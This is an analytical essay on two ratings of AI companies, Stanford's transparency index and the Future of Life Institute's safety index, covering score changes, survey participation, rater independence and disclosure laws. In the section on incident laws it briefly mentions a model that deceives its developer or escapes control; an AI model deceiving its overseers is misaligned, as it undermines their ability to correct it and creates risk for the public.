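Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score dropped significantly from the year before, to 40 out of 100 (the exact figure was 40.69). But between the two editions, the number of companies filing reports halved, and the team changed which companies it graded and rewrote most of the indicators.

The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or about six points, compared with 17 for the whole index. The other 11 points come from the change in which companies were graded. The five companies that left the index averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025. None of the newcomers filed a report, so their low scores could reflect secrecy, the missing reports or both.

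Of the nine companies, seven filed both times and two stopped:

| Companies | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that filed both times (average) | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic, which stopped filing | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Mistral, which stopped filing | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Anthropic and Mistral lost 21 points on average and the other companies lost two, but the 19-point difference doesn't show how much a company loses by giving up the report. Mistral's flagship in 2024 was a small model that anyone could download, and its flagship in 2025 was a closed commercial one, so it would probably have lost points even with a report. Anthropic lost less than Google, AI21 Labs, OpenAI and Meta, all of which filed. It also worked extensively with the team on its draft scores, so it had not really stopped taking part.

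The seven filers also had large individual changes in score that their average does not show. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five lost an average of 12.

Some of the lost points are due to stricter questions. Companies met 89% of the indicators on a model's capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025. They still described what their models could do, and 12 of the 13 published capability test results, but the team no longer gave a point for a loose description such as "text generation". It asked instead which capabilities the developer had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, a developer could get credit for naming whoever held a missing fact. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so nobody can say how many points the new questions added or removed overall.

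Some developers appear to have become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Both companies filed reports both times, so a missing report can't be the reason. However, these cases don't support a fall of 17 points.

### Filers and non-filers in the same year

Comparing companies within one edition avoids the problem of changing questions. In 2025 the seven filers averaged 54.1 and the six non-filers 25.0. Wan and colleagues also report how the gap varies across the index. Non-filers earned 25% as many points as filers on the resources that went into the model, 57% as many on the model itself and 51% as many on its later use. (The paper describes these percentages as shares of the indicators, but they fit its published averages only as ratios between the two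 groups.) Combined with the averages for each part, they give these scores:

| Part of the index | Indicators | Filed | Did not file | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 17.1 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Use of the model afterwards | 36 | 23.0 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| Whole index | 100 | 54.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |

Wan and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because companies that write their own reports disclose facts the team could not have found. The figures on resources fit this explanation well. Only those companies earned the point on 59% of the resource indicators, compared with 17% of the indicators on the model and 22% of those on its later use. But the gap in points is slightly larger for later use than for resources, even though the later-use indicators cover usage policies and user documentation, which companies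 often publish anyway. Facts the team could not have found are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Much of the overall gap comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Without them, the other filers (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 36.5, and the gap shrinks from 29 points to 11.5. Anthropic did not file but scored 46, higher than all four. DeepSeek did not file either, and it scored 32, one point above Meta, based on the paper's figures for how closely its results match Alibaba's.

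The type of business also matters. Stanford CRFM notes that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points on resources as the rest. All four filed, so there are no similar non-filers to compare them with. Among the seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers, Google and OpenAI filed and averaged 38, while the other five averaged 27. That 11-point gap is probably a fairer estimate than 29, but it is based on two filers and still includes any selection effect.

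### A test using facts that are public anyway

Wan and colleagues also try to measure the selection effect directly. They picked six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something to the public:

- code for training and running the model
- the model's weights
- a log of changes to the model
- terms of use
- the intermediate text that a model produces while working out an answer
- documentation on responsible use

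Filing a report should not help a developer meet these six criteria, because the team could find the evidence itself. Filers still met 4.6 of them on average, compared with 3.5 for non-filers, so the filers seem to have been more open to begin with.

Extending this to the whole index gives a rough split between selection and participation. On the six public indicators, the share met by filers was 18 percentage points higher than the share met by non-filers. If the selection effect were that large on every indicator, it would account for about 18 of the 29 points, leaving 11 for participation. If non-filers instead trailed by the same proportion on every indicator, participation would account for about 16. Both results are roughly similar to the 14.2 points from new disclosures in 2024 and the 9.71-point average gain from the response phase in 2025.

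The agreement may be luck, though, because the test depends on about two indicators. Every company met the indicators for change logs and terms of use, and only IBM met the one for code. Open weights made little difference, since three of the seven filers and two of the six non-filers had released them. Most of the gap comes from intermediate text and responsible-use documentation. All seven filers provided both, while the non-filers met these indicators in seven of 12 possible cases.

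Documentation is also the kind of evidence that the team's staff often overlooked. If they missed a few help pages that a company would have listed in its own report, part of this apparent selection effect is a participation effect. A better test would use perhaps 20 public indicators on which companies differ, and the team would choose them before scoring.

### What the FLI survey adds to a grade

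In the July 2026 FLI index, the five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, where a C is 2.0, and the other four averaged 0.58, a failing grade. The five respondents also took the top five places, which would happen only once in 126 times if answering had nothing to do with rank. But this separation depends on a difference of 0.01 between Z.ai, the lowest-scoring respondent, and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring company that did not answer.

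As in the FMTI, three companies account for much of the gap. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only respondents left are Meta and Z.ai, which average 1.10. The three excluded companies also have some of the largest research budgets in the industry and were publishing safety research long before the index existed.

The domain grades are more helpful, because the survey matters more in some domains than in others. Converting the published letters into numbers gives these averages:

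| Domain | Answered | Did not answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| Current harms | 1.82 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.88 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.42 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

The gap is 1.22 for current harms, where reviewers rely heavily on safety tests by outside researchers, and 1.45 for safety frameworks, which are public documents. Both are about as large as the gap for governance, where the survey supplies much of the evidence. The gap would be small in the first two areas if survey answers caused most of it. Since it isn't, most of the difference seems to have existed before the institute sent out its questions. The main alternative is that reviewers graded companies more generously in every area for cooperating. This can't be ruled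 out, because reviewers could see which companies had answered.

### Companies that started or stopped answering

Following the same company from one edition to the next removes most of the lasting differences between companies. Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions:

| Company | Answered in December 2025 | Answered in July 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes | D to D+ |
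| xAI | Yes | No | D to F |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C to C |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | D to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- to D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D to F |

Meta's grade rose after it started answering the survey, and xAI's fell after it stopped. No other company's grade improved. The two cases closely fit the idea that answering the survey raises a company's grade.

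But three of the other six companies fell too. DeepSeek, which didn't answer the survey either time, fell from D to F, as xAI did. Z.ai answered both times and still fell. Something unrelated to the survey was pushing grades down, and one likely cause is a change in what the institute measured. It added two indicators under current harms, one on major safety incidents and how companies responded, and one on military use of AI. xAI received an F in that domain. The panel also gained a new member, Robert Trager of Oxford University, and even one new reviewer can shift an average of a few people's grades.

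Each company's own conduct also changed. The institute credits Meta with a safety framework that gives more detail on identifying risks, and with bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. Reviewers could have raised Meta's grade for these alone. The institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and says that nothing links xAI's test results to its decisions about releasing a model.

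Under equal weights, the credit for survey engagement is worth about 0.07 points of the overall score. Meta scored 1.32 and a D+ starts at 1.3, so the credit could have raised its grade to a D+. xAI had a D in December, which should have meant a score of at least 1.0, and it scored 0.65 in July, so it lost at least 0.35. The missing credit would explain at most a fifth of that fall.

xAI also lost whatever its answers would have added on other indicators, but not all of it, because the institute carried over its old answers on whistleblowing. So the Meta and xAI cases are compatible with a small participation effect and are very weak evidence for a large one.

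### What credit ratings can teach

Researchers have studied a similar question about credit ratings, with far more data. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Usually the rating is solicited, meaning the borrower requests it, pays for it and gives the agency access to its managers and internal figures. Agencies also issue unsolicited ratings based mainly on public information, much as the FMTI team scores a company that doesn't file. Unsolicited ratings tend to be lower, and some borrowers have complained that agencies use them as a punishment.

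One early study, *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?*, used Standard & Poor's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. Unsolicited ratings were lower, but firms that didn't ask for a rating also had weaker finances, and this selection explained the difference. In Japan, however, unsolicited ratings stayed lower even after the analysis allowed for selection.

Poon and Chan (2010), in *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, similarly found that larger and more profitable firms were more likely to seek a rating, and firms with more debt were less likely to. The AI indices may have the same selection problem, since a developer with a good record and plenty of staff has more to gain from a report and can write it more easily.

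Selection does not seem to explain the whole difference, however. Poon, Lee and Gup (2009), in *Do Solicitations Matter in Bank Credit Ratings?*, studied 460 commercial banks in 72 countries. They estimated how an agency turns a bank's finances into a rating, separately for banks that asked to be rated and banks that did not, while allowing for the banks' choice of group. They then predicted the rating each bank would have received in the other group. Banks with unsolicited ratings would have received higher ones if they had asked, and banks with solicited ratings would have received lower ones if they had not.

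That would count as a participation effect, but it leaves open whether the agencies were being unfair. One way to check is to look at later defaults. If banks with unsolicited ratings default less often than their ratings imply, the agency was too harsh. Gibert reports in *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* (2020) that Bannier and colleagues found lower default rates among non-American banks with unsolicited ratings from Standard & Poor's, and concluded that the agency had rated them low for strategic reasons. Gibert nevertheless thinks the evidence from this and several similar studies is compatible with both strategic behavior by the agencies and selection among the borrowers.

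An agency might also lower a rating because it sees a firm's failure to request one as a bad sign. In the model of Zhao, Moreira and Wang, firms whose performance is declining are less likely to ask for a rating, so a cautious agency treats not asking as a sign of risk. Their data fit this prediction. An FLI reviewer who marks down a company for ignoring the survey may be reasoning the same way. The inference is fair only if companies with worse safety practices are less likely to reply, and nine companies are far too few to test that.

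Even with hundreds of borrowers, detailed accounts and a record of who later defaulted, researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from asking for a rating. The AI indices have six to 14 companies per edition and no agreed outcome to check the grades against. The raters would have to collect different data, because better statistics can't make up for these limits.

### Scoring every company twice

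A rater could largely determine how much taking part raises a score by scoring every company twice, once before it submits anything and once afterwards, and publishing both scores.

For the FMTI, the team would choose its companies, search public sources for each one and score what it finds, before sending any invitations. It would then invite the companies, receive their reports and score them again by the same criteria. A company that files nothing would keep its first score, unless it replies to a draft. Suppose two companies file and two do not:

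| Company | First score | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (files) | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| B (files) | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| C (does not file) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| D (does not file) | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the final scores, the only ones readers see today, the filers average 51 and the others 25, a gap of 26 points. In the first scores, given before anyone filed, the averages were 40 and 25, so 15 points of the gap are the selection effect. The other 11 are the average gain from filing.

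The team would need to label each gained point as either a new disclosure or a public fact that the scorers had missed. Bommasani and colleagues published a version of this breakdown in 2024, separating the new information in each company's score from facts that were already public. But they worked from the companies' reports, so their breakdown doesn't show what they would have found on their own. A first score, made before they saw those reports, would have shown that.

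If scorers know that a company will file a report, they may search less carefully and give it too low a first score. Freezing the first scores before the invitations go out prevents this, and also stops the team from revising a first score after reading the company's report. A company could still delay an announcement until after the first score to show a bigger gain, but this would not help its final score, which decides its rank.

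The extra work is moderate. The team already searches public sources for companies that file nothing, and it would have to do the same for the filers. It could then check its results against each filer's report to see which public documents it had missed, and use that to estimate how much it misses for companies that never reply.

The Future of Life Institute could do something similar by having its reviewers grade each company from the public evidence, submit those grades, and only then receive the survey answers and grade again. Only companies that answered would need a second grade (five of the nine in 2026). The institute should leave the survey engagement indicator out of the first round. Reviewers might be reluctant to change a grade they had just given, which would understate the survey's effect on grades. To check for this, the institute could give a few reviewers all the evidence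 at once and compare their grades with the others' second grades.

Two scores would still not show what a silent company would have gained by taking part. The companies that file may have the most unpublished facts to offer, as AI21 Labs did in 2024, and a silent company might gain as little as OpenAI did. Poon and colleagues had to apply a statistical model to 460 banks to answer this question. If a rater kept publishing first scores for several years and a silent company then filed, the rater could answer it more simply by comparing that company's gain with its earlier scores.

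## Keeping raters independent of the companies they grade

A rater has a reason to grade a company leniently if it wants the company to answer its questions again the next year. Companies can legally stop taking part at any time, and the rater can't make them return. This pressure is stronger on the FMTI team than on the Future of Life Institute, because many FMTI points depend on facts that only the company knows. Besides measuring how open companies are, Wan and colleagues hope to make them more open, which is hard to do without staying in contact with them.

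The institute refuses money from the big technology companies, but it campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Readers may therefore suspect the FLI index of being too harsh, whereas they may suspect the FMTI of being too lenient.

### Do companies leave after a bad grade?

There is little sign that companies tend to quit after receiving low grades, a pattern that would threaten a rater's access. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the FMTI, the two that stopped filing, Anthropic and Mistral, had scored 51 and 55 in 2024. OpenAI (49), Google (47) and Amazon (41) had scored lower, and all three filed again.

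The FLI grades of December 2025 support the same conclusion. Z.ai, xAI and Meta each received a D. Z.ai answered the next survey as before, xAI stopped answering and Meta answered for the first time.

The FMTI team also criticized companies that filed reports in 2025. Wan and colleagues tightened the criteria for many questions, reported a fall in scores, and printed examples of companies becoming more secretive, with the old and new answers side by side. Four of the five companies in those examples (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI) had written reports for the team that year. Stanford's article on the results criticized Google, which had also filed, for releasing its Gemini 2.5 documentation late.

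The team could still be lenient in ways outsiders can't see, such as deciding not to ask a question or accepting a vague answer. The best place to look for leniency is in the changes to the criteria.

### When companies advise on the questions

The FMTI team's decision to ask for the five largest items in a category, instead of all of them, is the clearest case of company influence. The team made this change partly as a result of dialogue with companies. It now applies to about 20 of the 100 indicators, covering data sources, products, distribution channels and customers.

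Limiting the questions to a developer's five largest data sources may have made them answerable, since a developer may have thousands of sources and the top five probably account for most of the data. It may also have let companies leave out awkward sources, because the team ranks sources by volume and a small one can cause the biggest dispute. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors. Books take up little space next to billions of web pages, so a disputed collection of them might never appear among a developer's five largest sources.

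Companies gained few points from the change in questions. Ten of the 12 indicators on data acquisition cover the five largest sources, and companies met 31% of the 12 on average. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. If impracticality had been the only problem with the old questions, more companies should have answered the new ones.

The team also made changes that probably no company asked for. It now accepts a test as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. Two companies met that standard for tests of their models' capabilities, one for tests of risks, and none for tests of safeguards.

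Raters should be slow to drop a question just because companies dislike it. Some people worry, for example, that a company would help thieves by describing how it protects its model's weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the White House had published nothing on this subject, according to Wan and colleagues. The FMTI team later asked about these protections anyway, and eight of the 13 companies gave a sufficient answer, including Google and Anthropic, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other facts.

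A rater can usually tell useful advice from pressure by whether an objection is about how to measure something or whether to reveal it. Google raised both kinds of objection in its 2025 report. It pointed out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact, which the raters could address by choosing one. It also argued that publishing computing figures would expose trade secrets. That may be a good reason for Google to accept a zero on the question, but not for raters to remove it for every company.

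The team finished reviewing its 2025 indicators in April, just before it invited companies to file, so the advice must have come mostly from conversations during earlier editions. Wan and colleagues do not name the companies that gave it, so readers cannot check whether the companies that asked for a change were the ones that gained from it.

Companies get a courtesy preview of the release materials after the scores are final, so the preview can't raise anyone's grade. But it gives them time to prepare a response before their critics see the materials.

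### Ties between the FMTI team and the companies

Personal and financial ties could also influence a score. The FMTI team has listed its authors' company ties in every edition, starting with Stanford CRFM's paper in 2023. In the 2025 list, Percy Liang reports a research post at Google that ended in 2012, consulting work for Microsoft until May 2023, and Together AI, a company he co-founded in 2022 that sells access to open models. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024.

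The most delicate case is Kevin Klyman, one of four authors who share equal credit for the 2025 edition. He took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Bommasani and colleagues had listed him in 2024 as having no ties to any graded company. Wan and colleagues disclose the move on the first page of their paper and state that the team finalized all scores before October, that Klyman did no work on the project afterward, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

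That disclosure is good, but it gives only the date he started the job. People usually talk to a new employer for weeks or months before starting, and the team was discussing draft scores with companies in August and September. Wan and colleagues do not say when Klyman's talks with Google began or whether he scored Google's report. Nothing suggests that Google benefited. Its score fell by six points, and two people scored every indicator independently. The team could remove any remaining doubt by publishing both scorers' original marks for Google.

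Stanford's December 9 article also lists Klyman as one of its four authors and doesn't mention his new job. The byline may only credit his earlier work, but readers can't confirm that by comparing the article with the paper.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the FMTI, and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that these had no effect on the scores. A skeptic might doubt this because IBM received the highest score in the index's history. However, the team publishes IBM's answers beside the criteria, so anyone can check whether IBM disclosed its training costs or the size of its data, which makes the partnerships matter less.

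A list of employers also misses some relevant roles. Bommasani, who leads the FMTI, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The 2025 paper finds that companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues mention his role in a footnote. It ties him to a set of rules instead of a company, but it belongs in the same list.

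### The Future of Life Institute's donors and campaigns

The Future of Life Institute accepts no donations from Big Tech or from companies that seek to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). It says that donors do not influence its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who has sat on its board since it was founded.

Tallinn is an important exception. Fortune (2020) reported that he made his money from Skype and was an early investor in DeepMind. The institute grades DeepMind, which now belongs to Google. Tallinn also led the first major funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic has come first in recent editions of the index. He does not grade companies, and the outside panel's averages decide the order. But every edition should state whether any board member holds shares in a graded company.

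Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants soon after it began in 2014, according to its *Finances* page. Years later he founded xAI, which the institute grades and has given an F. The institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Part of the large gift he made in 2021 serves as an endowment, so the institute relies less on pleasing donors each year. In 2026 Buterin said that his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's political stance, and warned that big campaigns on AI safety could backfire (CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*). The disagreement supports the institute's claim that he doesn't control it.

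The Future of Life Institute chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but its description of the method doesn't define a conflict. Campaigning evidently doesn't count as one, since one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Axios noted that several reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The rule would be clearer if the institute listed each reviewer's paid work, shareholdings and campaign roles, as the FMTI team does for company ties.

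The rule also applies only to reviewers, although other people supply much of the evidence. The institute uses safety tests from the Center for AI Safety, whose results page Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. Wan and colleagues list Hendrycks among xAI's contacts for the FMTI. This connection did not visibly help xAI, which received an F for current harms, but the institute should disclose such ties too.

The institute's campaigns affect the criteria more directly. In October 2025 it organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The July 2026 index includes endorsement of that statement as an indicator. Z.ai's chief executive had signed it. A few employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also signed, but their leaders had not.

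Two of the ten indicators under information sharing reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey or backing its campaign. The indicators have equal weight, so either answering the survey or signing on to the campaign could have lifted xAI out of an F.

The reviewers seem to have given these indicators little weight. Z.ai answered the survey, its chief executive signed the statement, and the company had signed the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Alibaba Cloud had done none of these, but both companies received a D for information sharing.

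Even so, the indicator does not belong in the grade. A company's position on a ban matters to the public, but a careful developer might oppose this one because it thinks governments couldn't enforce it, and a careless developer could sign without changing its practices. The institute could list endorsements beside the grades and let readers decide how much weight to give them.

### Do the two indices agree?

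If these ties strongly affected the results, the two indices should rank companies quite differently, since one comes from a university center with industry partners and the other from a campaign group. Eight companies appear in both latest editions:

| Company | FMTI score, 2025 | FLI score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
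| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba / Alibaba Cloud | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). DeepSeek is the main exception because it earned FMTI points for publishing details of its model and computing, which count for little in an index of safety practices.

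The agreement is some evidence that neither rater is biased for or against particular companies. It doesn't show that the grades are at the right level, because a campaign group could grade every company too harshly, or a university team could grade every company too kindly, without changing the ranking.

### What companies say about their grades

Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 FLI index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models like its own. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

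This objection is fair for some indicators. One covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer that gives away the weights can't fully prevent. EleutherAI made a similar complaint about the FMTI in 2023. But Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so, and a developer with open weights can still publish one. Alibaba, which also gives away model weights, received a C- for current harms, while Mistral received an F. Mistral scored only 18 in the 2025 FMTI, where the team graded a closed flagship model.

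The institute could respond by marking indicators that don't fit open models as "not applicable" and explaining how reviewers should treat them. It should do this for every open developer, including those that have never complained.

Companies may well discuss their grades internally, but answering the institute's survey is weak evidence that they care about safety. xAI answered the first three surveys, and the reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in 2026. The institute's Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that the rise in participation "shows that they care". A rater that presents participation as its own success has another reason to keep companies happy.

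### Safeguards and what they cost

Four safeguards would make it easier for raters to be strict. Both raters already use parts of them:

| Safeguard | Current practice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria before contacting companies | The FMTI team did this in 2025. The institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition. | A bad question stays until the next edition |
| Keep a public log of contacts | The FMTI team names 39 employees at ten companies, without dates or subjects | Employees may speak less freely |
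| Separate the staff who talk to companies from those who score them | Institute staff run the survey and an outside panel grades. FMTI team members do both jobs. | Scorers know less about what a company meant |
| Fall back on a score from public evidence | The institute grades every company it selects. The FMTI team did this for six of 16 non-participants. | More searching |

Fixing the criteria in advance only partly protects an annual index, because the rater's conversations with companies this year influence next year's questions. The rater could publish its proposed changes and invite signed comments from anyone. Companies with large policy departments would probably send most of the comments, so the rater would have to seek out critics and customers who have no staff to write them.

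A contact log would record the date and subject of each exchange and any change that followed. It would also fill gaps in the current list of names. DeepSeek, for example, responded to its FMTI draft but is not among the ten companies listed. Job titles would be enough for junior employees, who shouldn't have to defend their employer's answers in public.

A team of eight authors could rotate the jobs of scoring companies and handling their questions, so that nobody scores a company they have dealt with directly. Each of the 13 companies needs two scorers and one person to handle its questions, which makes 39 assignments, or about five per person. The total work would be much the same, although scorers would sometimes need to ask a colleague what a company had meant.

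The fallback score does the most to shift power from companies to the rater. Suppose a company would score 40 from public evidence and 55 with its own report. If the rater drops companies that withdraw, the company can leave without a score, and the rater loses coverage. If the rater publishes the 40 instead, the company loses 15 points by leaving, so the rater can be strict with less risk of losing the company. The fallback score gives the rater little leverage over a company like OpenAI, which gained just one point when it wrote its own report in 2024, but the rater would also lose less if such a company left.

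Any team member who starts talking to a graded company about a job should tell the team and stop working on that company's score. People are often reluctant to reveal a job search, and some would keep quiet, so when a team member leaves for a graded company, the rater should have someone else score that company again from the written evidence and publish any differences.

### What laws can require instead

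Companies can't withdraw from a law, so legal disclosure duties could make raters less dependent on companies' goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report publicly on their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates similar duties. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to impose penalties since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the EU code of practice, but signing it is voluntary. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

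These laws still leave a lot to the companies:

| Subject | Legal duty | Who sees the information | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | California: publish one | Everyone | Much of the content, such as any promise to pause development |
| Serious incidents | California: report within 15 days; New York: within 72 hours | Authorities | Telling the public |
| Training data | EU: publish a summary | Everyone | What the company paid for licensed data and to data workers |
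| How a model should behave | EU code: describe it, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Regulators | Publishing the description |
| Whistleblowing | California: protect employees who report certain dangers | Employees | Publishing the internal policy |

The laws have had some effect on frameworks, but a law that makes a company publish one can still let the company lower its own standards. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, in line with the EU code. The institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But its reviewers also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds.

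Incident reports help raters even less, because they go to the authorities. California and New York also define a reportable incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a risk materially greater. Companies have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Crossing a dangerous capability threshold in testing does not by itself count as an incident. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California's deadlines apply to it anyway, but they do not cover crossed thresholds, which the institute recommends reporting to the authorities.

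The laws are also narrow in scope. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Training one would cost many times the $10 million that IBM spent on its Granite model. The law gave IBM no reason to publish, yet IBM published far more than the largest developers did. The EU's requirement for a public summary of training data reaches further, because it applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signed the code. The FMTI team has aligned its questions with the official template for these summaries, so in future editions it should be able to take some answers from documents that companies have to publish.

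SB 53 also makes voluntary answers more trustworthy. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their safety frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. On a plain reading, this covers what a company tells a rater. Although Anthropic was free not to answer the survey, its answer that it had substantially implemented its framework carries some legal risk if it is badly wrong.

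Raters can also ask companies to publish documents that the law or the code already makes them write. Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI have signed the part of the EU code that calls for a description of how each model should behave, but the institute found no detailed public description from any of them. A company that has already written one for regulators can't plausibly say it is too busy to prepare it. It may have good reasons to keep parts of it private, and the rater can ask for those reasons and publish them.
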